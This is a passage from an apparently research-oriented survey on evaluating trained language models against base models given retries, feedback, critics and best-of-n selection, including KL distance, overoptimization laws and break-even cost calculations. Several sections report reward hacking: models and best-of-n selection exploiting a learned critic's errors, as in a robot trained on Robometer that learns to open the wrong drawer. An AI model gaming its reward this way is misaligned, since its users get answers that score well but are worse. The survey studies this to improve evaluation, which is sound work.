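Of the three existing methods, ACE beat retry in five of the six settings, Reflexion in four and Dynamic Cheatsheet in two. All three did worse than retry with GLM-4.7-FlashX on WebShop, by 4 to 11 points. Many of the differences could be due to chance. Only four gains and two losses among the 18 comparisons had 95% confidence intervals that excluded zero, and these intervals do not account for the variation from running the models again.

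VEX² prompts the model to list several possible plans after each failure, divide the remaining trials among them and choose one for the next trial. It beat retry in all six settings, by 1.6 to 17 points. Both intervals for GLM-4.7-FlashX included zero, so its benefit for that model is uncertain. With GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop, it had a clear 17-point lead over retry but led Reflexion by only one point, with an interval from −8 to 10.

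The results also show that a single attempt would be a misleading baseline. VEX² raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score on MiniWoB from 75.5% to 93.9%, a gain of more than 18 points, but retrying without memory accounts for almost 12 of those points.

To examine when reflections help, Bai and colleagues then varied how often agents based on GPT-4o-mini received the reflections they had written. On AlfWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, the agents solved 74.6% of cases when they never received them, 76.1% when they always did and 81.3% when the software withheld them a quarter of the time. On HotPotQA, agents that always received their reflections were slightly ahead in the second, third and fourth trials but finished at 49%, compared with 50% for those that never did. None of these differences in final score was statistically clear.

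The totals were similar, but the agents solved partly different cases. On AlfWorld, the agent that always saw its reflections solved 15 cases that the agent without them missed, but failed on 13 that the other solved. Reflections also reduced how often agents exactly repeated a failed sequence of actions, from 38% of the time to 11%, but most of the new sequences failed too. A reflection that misdiagnoses the failure can keep the agent from a solution that a fresh attempt would have found.

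No weights changed in any of these experiments, so they don't measure a gain from training, but their design can help measure one. A researcher can run memory-free retry for both the start model and the trained model, then see how much a critique adds for each. Each model has to make its own first attempt, but its retry and critique conditions can share that attempt. VRL-Bench calls for caution because it equalises the number of trials and the limits on actions, but not tokens or model calls, so the methods with memory could use extra computation to write their notes.

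### Training models to use feedback

Baronio and colleagues tested QwQ-32B before and after training, with and without feedback. They trained it in two ways. In single-turn training, the model learned from independent attempts. In multi-turn training, it wrote up to four programs in a row for the same task, and saw its earlier programs and the results of running them.

They then tested the start model and both trained models on 100 new tasks. Each model wrote 128 programs per task, either as 128 independent attempts or as 16 sequences of eight with feedback between programs. A task counted as solved if any of the 128 was correct. The speed score is the speed of the fastest correct program relative to a standard PyTorch implementation, averaged over the tasks.

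| Model | Solved, no feedback | Solved, with feedback | Speed, no feedback | Speed, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start model | 54% | 57% | 0.42× | 0.53× |
| Single-turn training | 73% | 82% | 0.70× | 0.85× |
| Multi-turn training | 76% | 82% | 0.65× | 1.10× |

Without feedback, multi-turn training raised the speed score by 0.23, slightly less than the 0.28 from single-turn training. With feedback, multi-turn training raised it by 0.57 and single-turn training by 0.32. Multi-turn training therefore looks better only when the test provides feedback. The start model gained less from feedback than either trained model, so in this case giving it the same feedback did not close the gap between it and the trained models.

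However, multi-turn training used more feedback at each step, scoring 64 programs per task while single-turn training scored 16. The single-turn model had stopped improving after 50 steps, which suggests that more scores of the same kind would not have helped it much.

Single-turn training may prepare a model badly for feedback partly because it makes the model repeat itself. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) looked at questions that such a model had answered wrongly five times in a row, despite requests to try again. In nearly 70% of these cases, the model gave the same wrong answer every time.

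By contrast, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*, found no clear advantage from multi-turn training, even when the test included feedback. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K with either single-turn or multi-turn training, and tested every version with eight separate attempts and with eight turns in which the model was told when its answer was wrong. Multi-turn training lowered the score for separate attempts, though the loss was smaller when the training reward was higher for solving the problem in fewer turns.

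Liu and colleagues also warn against comparing one model's score after eight turns with another model's pass@8. Both models get eight attempts, but only the first is told which of its earlier answers failed. Their own pass@8 results may measure little more than the accuracy of one attempt, because they tested at temperature 0, where separate attempts should hardly differ.

The content of the feedback may explain much of the disagreement with *Kevin*. A compiler error or a timing result shows a programmer where to look, while a message saying that a school-maths answer is wrong rules out only that answer.

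Retries during training can also help a model that will receive no feedback in use. In *ReAPO*, Dao, Morton-Ferguson and colleagues (2026) modified GRPO so that the model could try again after a wrong answer. The algorithm scored each attempt separately, so a failed attempt earned no credit when the retry succeeded. They then tested the models' first attempts without feedback. Across seven tests of mathematics and science, Qwen3-4B averaged 19.0% before training, 28.8% after GRPO and 31.0% after training with retries.

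The extra 2.2 points might have come from extra feedback alone. GRPO received 16 correctness verdicts per problem, while the new method received up to 32. Dao and colleagues tested this on a smaller model by giving GRPO 32 independent attempts per problem, and it still scored lower. A version that retried even after a right answer also scored lower, although it used more tokens. At least for this model, it seems to matter that the extra attempts went to problems the model had just failed.

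### Critics that exist only in the laboratory

The opposite error is to give the start model a critic that its users won't have. Suppose a company in the running example has an answer key for its test problems and uses it to stop sampling once an answer is correct. With up to three tries, the start model scores 50.9%, which beats the trained model's 46.0% with one. But customers' questions come without a key, and with one try at each, the start model scores 27.5% and the trained model still scores 46.0%, so the company would have chosen the wrong model if it had relied on the first comparison.

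WebShop provides a critic of this kind. The benchmark's software reports whether the model bought the right product, then resets the shop for another try. A real shop would do neither, and the customer would have to return any wrong purchases.

The trained model's rewards came from an answer key, which could justify giving the start model the key too. But training lets a model carry some of the key's benefit over to questions that have no key, and for a product that is much of the point of training. A comparison of products should therefore give the start model only critics that can run in deployment. If the claim is about ability, both models can have the key.

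Many critics can be used after deployment. A reward model that scored attempts during training can usually score new ones, and a customer's own test suite may be available for code. If a developer has such a critic but tests the start model without it, the comparison leaves out help that users could have had. The trained model should also be tested with the critic, which gives four scores to report, one for each model with and without it.

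*Bayesian Test-Time Inference of Task-Aligned Similarity from Weak Interactive Feedback* (2026) is an example of clear reporting. A table lists whether each method uses the same candidate answers, the same scores and a history of feedback, and how many extra critic calls it makes. One baseline can use the hidden criterion that generates the feedback, and the paper treats its result only as an upper bound.

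### Whether training labels and test labels can be equated

Equalising the feedback in training and at test time would require a common unit, and the number of scores isn't a suitable one. The main training run in *Kevin* used about 20,000 scores, on at most 180 tasks. Testing one model with 128 programs on each of 100 tasks took another 12,800 scores. The totals are similar, but the second set comes from the tasks that decide the result. Few researchers would accept a result if someone trained a model on those 12,800 scores and then reported its performance on the same tasks, yet choosing the best of 128 programs by their true scores uses the same information.

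Here too, a defender of the start model can reasonably argue that a verdict doesn't supply the solution, and the model still has to produce it. This argument is good for proofs and long programs but poor for multiple-choice questions, where a model can guess the right answer, as the random guesses on CommonSenseQA showed.

Information theory offers a more careful count, but not a solution. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit, and less if the outcome is predictable. In the running example, a verdict on one of the start model's attempts carries a full bit for an easy problem. For a hard problem, it carries only

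−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29 bits.

Yet the verdict on a hard problem may be more useful, because it can identify a rare correct answer that the selector would otherwise have missed, though it helps only with that problem. A verdict of the same size during training might slightly improve thousands of later answers, or none, depending on how similar the later problems are. The relative value of the two uses therefore varies.

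Researchers can often give both models the same feedback at test time and treat the feedback used in training as part of what they are testing. But to test whether training makes better use of the same feedback, they need to give both sides the same total amount. The cleanest way is to use one set of labels, all from training problems, for both sides. Researchers fine-tune the model on the labelled attempts, and separately use the same labels to train a critic that selects among the starting model's answers. Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifier on labels of this kind.

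## One critic used for training and for selection

The same critic's scores can be used as rewards to train one copy of the model and to choose which of the start model's attempts to submit. The WebGPT experiment did this, and human judges decided which method's answers were better. Sharing the critic makes the feedback more equal, but it also exposes both methods to the critic's mistakes, because both favour whatever it scores highly.

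### Why the final judge must be different

A critic's score is a proxy for the quality that users care about, the true score. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that the share of any gain in proxy score that is real is then, on average,

Var(true score) / (Var(true score) + Var(noise)).

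If the two variances are equal, half of the gain in proxy score is a gain in true score. For example, the best of 16 attempts has a proxy score about 2.5 above average and a true score about 1.25 above average, both measured in standard deviations of true quality.

In this simple model, more selection always raises the true score, though by less than it raises the critic's score. Other kinds of error can make the true score fall. Suppose one in a thousand of the start model's answers has a serious flaw that earns the critic's highest scores. The best of 64 attempts then has the flaw 6% of the time, and the best of 1,000 has it 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning can lead to the same result, because a high reward for one flawed attempt makes similar attempts more likely. Researchers call it overoptimization when a method keeps raising the proxy score while the true score falls.

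If the critic also judged the final comparison, these flawed answers would count as successes, and even a worthless critic would appear to help. For example, a critic could assign every possible answer a fixed random number. The highest-scoring of 64 attempts would then beat a fresh single attempt 64 times out of 65 by the critic's scores, but human judges would prefer it only half the time.

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot's control model to open a middle drawer. In some training runs the reward came from Robometer, a model that scores camera images of the robot at work, and in others it came from the simulator's record of whether the task was complete. Before this training, the robot succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the upper drawer instead 14.1% of the time. The table shows the changes after training.

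| Source of the reward | Success (points) | Wrong drawer (points) | Robometer's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | +0.137 |
| Simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 | +0.062 |

Training on Robometer produced no more successes than training on the simulator's record, and many more wrong-drawer failures. On a physical robot, these failures rose from 8.3% of trials to 24.2% after training on Robometer, and to 10.0% after training on the simulator's record. If Robometer had also been used to evaluate the results, training on it would have looked more than twice as effective as training on the simulator's record.

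Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure involved the wrong drawer. A routine check of the critic would have missed this weakness, because most failures made little progress and were easy to tell from successes, which raised the average. The success rate alone would not have revealed the problem either, since successes rose along with the wrong-drawer failures. A separate judge is therefore most useful when it also records how attempts fail.

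### KL distance

Researchers often measure how far a method has moved from the start model by its KL distance. For each possible answer, they take the logarithm of the ratio between its new probability and its old one, then average these logarithms over the answers that the new method produces:

KL = Σ P_new(answer) × log(P_new(answer) / P_start(answer)).

With natural logarithms, which this section uses throughout, the unit is the nat. Suppose training changes the probabilities of three answers from 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The distance is

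0.78 log(0.78/0.60) + 0.20 log(0.20/0.30) + 0.02 log(0.02/0.10) ≈ 0.09 nats.

The distance is zero if the probabilities are unchanged and positive otherwise, whether or not the answers have improved. Researchers usually prefer a small distance because it suggests the model has kept most of its other abilities.

Best-of-n also has a KL distance, even though it leaves the model's weights alone, because it changes how often users see each answer. To calculate it, imagine lining up all the start model's possible answers from the lowest critic score to the highest. Let u be an answer's position in this line, so that a single attempt is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. All n attempts land below u with probability uⁿ, so best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer at position u by n·uⁿ⁻¹. The average logarithm of this factor is

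KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The table gives some values. The win rate, n/(n + 1), is the chance that the critic scores the chosen answer above a single new attempt.

| Attempts (n) | KL distance (nats) | Win rate according to the critic |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |

Many papers treated the formula as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. The calculation above assumes that no single answer covers a noticeable part of the line. Each answer actually occupies an interval as wide as its probability, and best-of-n returns the answer whose interval contains the highest of the n positions. Treating all positions within an interval as the same answer discards some of the difference between the two distributions,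 which can never increase the KL distance.

In one example, a model has two equally likely outputs, and the critic scores one higher. Best-of-n returns the better output with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ. That output's probability can at most double, from 0.5 to 1, so the KL divergence from the original model never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The divergence is 0.46 nats with 4 attempts and 0.69 with 64, but the formula log n − (n − 1)/n gives 0.64 and 3.17. The win rate against a single attempt can't exceed 75%, counting ties as half a win, because a single attempt produces the better output half the time.

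The formula is close to exact at moderate n when answers are long and each one is very improbable, but it can be far off for short answers. When Beirami and colleagues tested a model on prompts such as asking for the capital of France, the formula overstated the distance even at about 20 attempts. Plots that use it can therefore exaggerate how far best-of-n has moved from the start model, which makes best-of-n look worse than it is compared with a trained model at the same distance.

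### How far each method can push a critic

Measuring overoptimization requires many true scores, and human judgements are expensive. In 2022, Gao and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, set aside a tenth for validation, and trained smaller reward models on the rest to act as critics, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then applied best-of-n and reinforcement learning with each critic, mostly to a start model of 1.2 billion parameters from the GPT-3 series, and tracked the gold score.

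The gold score first rose and then fell with both methods. With d standing for the square root of the KL distance, and α and β for constants that depend on the method and the critic, the curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β·log d).

The start model's average score is zero on this scale. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that d, which is four times the KL distance. The score declines slowly after the peak because the KL distance grows only with the logarithm of n. If the peak came at 64 attempts, the score would not return to the start model's level until almost 900,000 attempts. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 attempts, and it then correctly predicted the results of an experiment with up to 60,000.

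Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL distance from the starting model than best-of-n did to reach peak quality, and a larger one to do damage beyond that peak. Each training step starts from the model produced by the previous step, and some of the resulting changes add to the distance without affecting quality. Best-of-n stays close to the starting model. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL distance is a poor way to compare how much different methods have optimized against a critic.

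The two methods looked more alike at equal proxy scores. Reinforcement learning at first had a lower gold score than best-of-n for the same proxy score, but its gold score later reached a higher peak. Which method looked better therefore depended on whether they were compared early or at their peaks.

A developer who wants the best answers has no reason to hold either quantity equal. It makes more sense to compare the two models at their best, using true scores on a separate set of problems to choose n for the start model and the length of training for the trained model. The start model is a poor baseline if it gets too many attempts or too few.

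With both methods, larger critics and more training data led to higher gold scores, but critics trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger start model, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from the critic than the smaller one did, although its score peaked at almost the same KL distance. Penalizing this distance during reinforcement learning had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier. The researchers warned that this result might depend on their training settings, which were mostly defaults.

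### How much the critic's training data allows

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for the effect of the amount of training data. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the critic and K is the KL distance that a method may use, the best achievable gain in true score grows roughly as

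√min(log M, K).

The rule comes from a simple model in which the true scores of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution. The best of m such draws is about √(2 log m) standard deviations above average. A distance of K nats allows a search over roughly e^K answers, and M comparisons give information about at most 2M answers. The smaller of these two numbers limits the gain. Once K is larger than about log M, optimizing further against the critic can no longer help and may lead to overoptimization.

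The researchers tested the rule on critics of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model to provide the true scores. They trained the critics on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000, then used them to select among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest critic, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak true score, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. According to the fitted curve, increasing M from 600 to around 10,000 gave about half of the improvement gained by increasing it to 300,000.

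The exact form of the curve is less certain. A curve in log M, without the square root, fitted the smallest critic's results almost as well, and slightly better when the training labels were noisy. The experiment always used 300 comparisons per prompt, so a critic trained on more comparisons was also trained on more prompts. Some of the benefit may have come from the greater variety of prompts.

Aouad and colleagues obtained similar results for an idealised form of reinforcement learning, which they simulated by reweighting the start model's answers, without training a new model. Their results support the idea that the critic's data limits selection and idealised training in the same way, but do not explain the differences Gao and colleagues found with actual training.

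### Whether best-of-n makes the best use of a critic

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) shows that best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty are closely related in theory. Both increase the start model's probability of giving high-scoring answers. Best-of-n multiplies an answer's probability by n·uⁿ⁻¹, where u is the fraction of the start model's answers that score lower. Reinforcement learning, if it works perfectly, multiplies it by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the critic's score and β is the strength of the penalty.

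They then worked out which method of this kind gives the highest win rate at a given KL distance. Its factor is proportional to e^(cu), where the constant c sets the distance. Best-of-n comes very close to this ideal method. At the distance of best-of-4, their formulas give win rates of 80.4% for the ideal method and 80.0% for best-of-n. At the distance of best-of-16, the difference is about a hundredth of a percentage point.

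Beirami and colleagues also analysed sampling until an answer reaches a fixed score, which does worse than best-of-n in this respect. If a share w of the start model's answers reach that score, the method has a KL distance of log(1/w) and a win rate of 1 − w/2. At the same KL distance as best-of-4, its win rate is about 74%, although it needs only 1.9 attempts on average.

In all these results, the critic determines which answer wins. The results show that best-of-n efficiently raises the critic's score, which is also true for the worthless critic that assigns random scores. They also do not reflect the number of attempts, which is why Gui and colleagues call the comparison with trained models "not fully fair".

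The two methods still differ in practice because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also responds to their size. Best-of-n can therefore never make an answer more than n times as likely as before. If answers with the one-in-a-thousand flaw score 7β above all others, ideal reinforcement learning makes them about 1,100 times as likely relative to the others, and more than half of the trained model's answers then have the flaw. With best-of-16, only 1.6% do.

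Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, asked how well best-of-n does on the true score when the critic makes errors. They measured the critic's quality by its average squared error on the start model's answers. Some loss is unavoidable with an imperfect critic, and it grows with the size of the error and with how rarely the start model produces the answers that a better model would give. Best-of-n can keep the loss as low as any method could, but only if n is well chosen and none of the better model's answers is extremely rare for the start model. If this rarity is limited only on average, which is a weaker and more realistic condition, best-of-n can lose more than the best possible method.

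They also proved that best-of-n gets worse once n is too large, and saw this on GSM8K, where accuracy rose and then fell as the number of attempts increased. They proposed a selection method that penalises large departures from the start model's probabilities, and its performance does not decline as attempts are added.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) is a partial reply to that study, which Block also worked on. Sriraman and Block point out that a well-tuned best-of-n had mostly matched or beaten the more cautious method in the earlier experiments, and they argue that the theory had used the wrong measures. Reward models usually learn from comparisons between pairs of answers, so Sriraman and Block measure a critic's error by how often it ranks a pair wrongly, and a method's success by its true win rate. By these measures,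 best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good as any selection method, up to a logarithmic factor.

The two results are compatible because rare answers with extreme scores can dominate an average but have little effect on a win rate, where a disastrous answer counts as one loss, the same as an answer only slightly worse than its competitor. The win rate is a natural measure for a chatbot whose developer wants users to prefer its answers. The average true score seems more relevant for an agent whose rare mistakes do serious damage, so the earlier warning still applies there. When answers are simply right or wrong, the two measures are equivalent, and both studies support best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

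Neither study supports increasing n without limit. As a simple safeguard, Sriraman and Block propose choosing at random among the top-scoring fraction of the attempts. If that fraction is 5%, this method returns an answer with the one-in-a-thousand flaw about 2% of the time, even with a very large number of attempts, whereas best-of-1,000 returns one 63% of the time. The drawback is that the critic's win rate cannot exceed 97.5%. Aminian et al. (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, likewise found that a smoothed form of best-of-n reduces overoptimization, especially when the critic is poor.

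### Learning from good answers or learning to choose

A developer without a critic can either collect good answers and fine-tune the model on them, or collect labelled attempts and train a critic for best-of-n sampling. *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn* (Somerstep, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares these options mathematically for a simplified task in which a model must produce a string of bits.

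Fine-tuning has the advantage when the model is flexible enough to represent the correct rule exactly and the examples follow that rule. Let m be the number of training examples, T the length of an answer and V a measure of the model's flexibility called the VC dimension. Let α be the lowest chance, on any problem, that one of the start model's attempts is correct. If only the last bit of the answer counts, the errors are at most proportional to

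fine-tuning: V·log T / m

best-of-n: V·T·log m / (m·log(1/(1 − α))).

For answers 1,000 bits long, T is 1,000, while log T is about 7. Somerstep and colleagues show that this dependence on length can be real rather than just a weakness of the proof. With too few examples, the critic can be so poor that no number of attempts makes up for it. If the whole answer has to be correct, the factor T in the second formula falls to log T, and fine-tuning's advantage is much smaller.

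Their analysis also shows why the start model's ability matters. The best-of-n bound includes a factor of 1/log(1/(1 − α)), which is about 1.4 when α is 0.5 and almost 20 when α is 0.05, as on the hard problems in the running example.

Somerstep and colleagues found two situations where the order can reverse. In the first, the examples are perfect but the model cannot represent the rule behind them. In a case they construct, fine-tuning leads to a score of zero, even though another setting of the same model would score 100%. Fine-tuning teaches the model to predict each bit from the correct bits before it, and gives every bit equal weight. In the test, the model must continue from its own bits, and only the last one counts. Best-of-n can still do better than zero, because it only needs the start model to succeed sometimes and the critic to identify the successes.

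In the second situation, the model can represent the rule, but the examples do not follow it exactly. Both methods can eventually reach a perfect score, but best-of-n may need far fewer examples when the answers are long. Somerstep and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why, in Cobbe and colleagues' results on school mathematics, the verifier overtook fine-tuning as the number of training problems grew.

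These are worst-case results, so they show what can happen but not how often it does. The comparison also gives both methods the same number of examples, even though fine-tuning receives m complete correct answers, which contain more information than the m attempts labelled right or wrong that the critic learns from. A developer who has to pay experts for answers but can generate labels automatically could afford many more labels than answers.

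Somerstep and colleagues also assume that the critic comes from the same family of functions as the model that writes the answers. On many tasks, judging answers may be simpler than writing them, and *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* offers some evidence that this matters. Its experiments began with a small model that wrote summaries and a set of human preferences between pairs of summaries. Training the model directly on the preferences produced summaries that beat human-written ones 49.7% of the time. The second method used the same preferences to train a critic, which ranked 25 new summaries for each prompt, and the model then learned from the best and worst of them. The win rate for this method was 56.1%, with GPT-4o, a separate model, as the judge.

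The proposed explanation is that a good critic is easier to learn than a good writer. That would also be a reason to expect selection to work well. However, both conditions in the experiment involved training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the critic would have been more useful for choosing among the start model's summaries than for training.

### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

Training and selection need not be rivals. A developer can train a model so that its single answers resemble the ones that best-of-n would have chosen, and save most of the cost of each query. In Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, the training objective is to minimise the KL distance between the model's answers and those of best-of-n. A simplified version of the objective is to maximise

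(n − 1) × average of log F(answer) − KL(trained model, start model),

where F is the chance that one of the start model's answers scores lower. With n = 1 there is nothing to gain from moving, so the model stays where it is. A larger n gives more weight to the critic. The objective depends only on how the critic ranks answers, so a few extreme scores can't distort it.

Amini and colleagues tested this on a small model that wrote film reviews, with a classifier that rewarded positive ones. They varied the strength of each training method and identified the runs with the best trade-offs between KL distance and either reward or win rate. Their method produced half of the best runs on both measures, more than any other form of training. Best-of-n sampling itself still did better than all the training methods. Fine-tuning on the answers that best-of-n had chosen gave a poor trade-off.

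Gui and colleagues use the worst of the n attempts as well as the best, so the model also learns what to avoid. *BOND* describes a third method, which measures the mismatch between the trained model and best-of-n in both directions.

A model trained to imitate the start model's best-of-n answers is supposed to match the best-of-n score with one attempt, so the training has succeeded if the two scores are equal. If the trained model beats the start model's single attempts, the imitation has worked to some extent, but this doesn't show that training achieved anything selection could not. A perfect imitator also reproduces the critic's mistakes, so if best-of-64 returns a flawed answer 6% of the time, the imitator does too.

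Selecting with the same critic after this training optimizes the answers further against that critic. The best of 4 answers from a perfect imitator of best-of-16 has the same distribution as the best of 64 answers from the start model, because each of the 4 is already the best of 16. The KL distance from the start model rises from 1.84 to 3.17 nats. If the true score peaks between these two distances, selection will appear to harm the trained model, while still helping the start model at n = 4. A researcher who gives both models the same number of attempts should therefore check whether training has already achieved most of the improvement available from the critic.

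### Training a model for use with best-of-n

The other way to combine training and selection is inference-aware fine-tuning, which trains a model on the assumption that a critic will later choose among its attempts. It rewards the model for the quality of the attempt the critic would choose, rather than for the quality of each attempt, as ordinary training does.

The difference is easiest to calculate when the critic is an oracle. Ordinary training then optimizes pass@1, while training for best-of-8 optimizes pass@8. In the running example, pass@8 has almost no room to improve on the easy problems but plenty on the hard ones.

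Suppose such training leaves the start model's chance on easy problems at 0.50 and raises its chance on hard ones from 0.05 to 0.15:

| Model | One attempt | Eight attempts with an oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Start model | 27.5% | 66.6% |
| After ordinary training | 46.0% | 57.5% |
| After training for best-of-8 | 32.5% | 86.2% |

With one attempt per model, training for best-of-8 seems to have achieved little. With eight attempts and an oracle to select among them, the model trained for best-of-8 beats the start model by almost 20 points, while the model given ordinary training scores below the start model. The fair test of the best-of-8 model is the setting it was trained for, with both it and the start model given eight attempts and the same critic to select among them.

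When a learned critic replaces the oracle, training has to reward the true quality of the submitted answer, because rewarding the critic's score would encourage answers that exploit the critic's errors. Both this kind of training and the final comparison therefore need a separate judge.

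## Comparing at equal cost

A model that perfectly imitates best-of-16 gives equally good answers with one attempt per question instead of 16, but it has to be trained first. Which method costs less depends on what the comparison counts as a cost and how many questions the model will answer.

### What a budget can count

| Budget | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Complete answers or runs | Their length |
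| Generated tokens | All text a model writes, including reasoning and critiques | The text it reads, and the price of a token |
| Critic calls | Scores given to attempts | The cost of each score |
| Money | Everything with a price | Delays, and later changes in price |
| Waiting time | Time from question to answer | The number of machines at work |
| Training compute | Computation before the first query | Everything after it |

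Two methods can match on one measure, such as the number of attempts, and differ tenfold on another, such as the amount of text generated. If two models make four attempts each, but one writes 500 tokens per attempt and the other 5,000, the second generates ten times as much text. Ten attempts run in parallel take little longer than one, but cost about ten times as much. *Sleep-time Compute* (2025) estimates that generating the same text can cost roughly ten times as much when a model is served for fast replies as when there is no time pressure.

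The cost of the text a model reads also matters when prompts are long. *TurboEvolve* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of getting several new versions of a program from a model. Separate calls add the cost of the prompt every time, while a single call that asks for all the versions adds it once. If the prompt costs 9 cents and each answer costs 1 cent, ten versions cost $1.00 in separate calls and $0.19 in a single call. The main experiments kept spending on model calls equal across methods. Further experiments matched tokens, scoring compute and running time, each in a separate comparison.

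### The break-even point

Training has a one-off cost, while best-of-n costs extra on every query. Let C be the cost of training, a the cost of an attempt by the start model, v the cost of a critic call and b the cost of an attempt by the trained model. If the start model makes n attempts and the critic scores them all, the two methods have cost the same after Q queries when

C + Q·b = Q·n(a + v).

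Solving for Q gives

Q = C / (n(a + v) − b),

which is the training cost divided by the saving per query.

Suppose training costs $1,000, an attempt by either model costs $0.01 and a critic call costs $0.002. Four attempts with four critic calls cost $0.048, so using one attempt by the trained model instead saves $0.038 per query, and training pays for itself after about 26,300 queries. A service with 1,000 queries a day would reach that point within a month, while a researcher with 500 problems would never reach it.

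The formula assumes that both methods give equally good answers. This is nearly true in the running example if the critic accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The start model scores 45.5% with four attempts and this critic, while the trained model scores 46.0% with one attempt and no critic.

When the two methods differ in accuracy, the saving per query should include the value of the additional correct answers. If a correct answer is worth $1, the trained model's half-point lead is worth about half a cent per query, and the break-even point falls to around 23,000 queries. If the trained model were five points less accurate, training would never recover its cost, because the lost answers would be worth more than the savings on sampling.

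The break-even point also depends on how the start model samples. If it stops at the first answer the critic accepts, accuracy stays the same, but in the running example it averages 2.3 attempts per query instead of four, and the break-even point rises from 26,300 queries to about 58,000. Longer answers from the trained model also raise the break-even point. If they cost three times as much as the start model's, it is about 55,600 queries, and if they cost 4.8 times as much, training saves nothing.

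A critic may also have a one-off cost. If the developer can train the model against an answer key but would need a $600 learned critic to select among the start model's answers, training costs only $400 more upfront, which the developer recovers after about 10,500 queries.

### Break-even points in practice

In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, Bhatnagar (2026) calculated a break-even point between training and best-of-n sampling for image generation. The starting model was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and the trained model was a version taught by reinforcement learning to follow prompts about objects, counts, colours and positions. Best-of-16, with another model as the critic, used about 16 times as much compute per prompt as generating one image with the trained model. At that rate, the compute saved would equal 1,000 GPU-hours of training after about 134,000 prompts.

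But across 398 new prompts, best-of-16 was 9.3 points less accurate than a single image from the trained model when two automatic judges both had to approve an image. Human judges saw a smaller gap, of 5.5 points in one check and 6.5 in another. Most of the gap came from prompts that specified a position, such as one object to the left of another, which made up a fifth of the set. For these prompts, a person found a correct image among eight from the start model 52% of the time, while a single image from the trained model was correct 92% of the time.

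On the other prompts, best-of-16 was about as good as the trained model, so 134,000 prompts is a fair estimate of the break-even point for them. A person who looked through up to three of the start model's images also did about as well. With three images instead of 16, training would save only two images per prompt, and the break-even point would rise to roughly a million prompts. This leaves out the person's time, which probably costs more than the images, since each image took only about 1.4 seconds of GPU time to generate.

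The training cost depends on which stages are included. *ML-Agent* (2025) reports spending $322.81 to train a model for machine-learning tasks before its first use, and estimates that the model typically needs a few thousand runs to recover this. Collecting example runs cost $214.47, fine-tuning on them $79.20 and reinforcement learning $29.14. All three costs are relevant to someone deciding whether to build the whole system, but if they already have the fine-tuned model and are deciding whether to add reinforcement learning, only the last is relevant, and the cost to recover is 11 times smaller.

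The compute used on failed settings also counts toward the total. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers. On one set of problems, the final fine-tuning run took 7.0 GPU-hours and the reinforcement learning run took 27.1. But the researchers had also tried eight other fine-tuning configurations. With those and the evaluations included, the totals were 31.0 GPU-hours for fine-tuning and 32.0 for reinforcement learning.

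How a developer serves the model can matter even more. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) trains a small model to do in one call a task that otherwise takes two. The training broke even after about 283 requests when the model served them one at a time, but after about 11,115 when it served them in batches, presumably because the second call uses few extra resources in a batch. A version trained on fewer labels broke even after only 112 requests, but its accuracy was 55% instead of 100%, so comparing its break-even point with the others isn't fair.

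### Who pays for training

The break-even point matters to someone who pays for both training and use. Someone who downloads an already trained model pays only for use, so the trained model saves them money from the first query. A company that sells access to its model has to recover the cost of training, but can spread it over all its customers.

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes evaluations for buyers from evaluations for researchers. Buyers should compare the dollar prices they will pay. Researchers who want to know why one method works better should control for compute instead, since prices fall over time and large providers can charge less. Substitutes for price can mislead buyers. For example, Mistral published a chart that compared models by the number of parameters they use for each token. By that measure, its Mixtral 8x7B looked about as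 cheap as Llama 2 13B, but one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral.

Scientific claims about efficiency have to include the compute used for training, which claims about new abilities can leave out. The more queries the trained model answers, the less this compute adds to each one.

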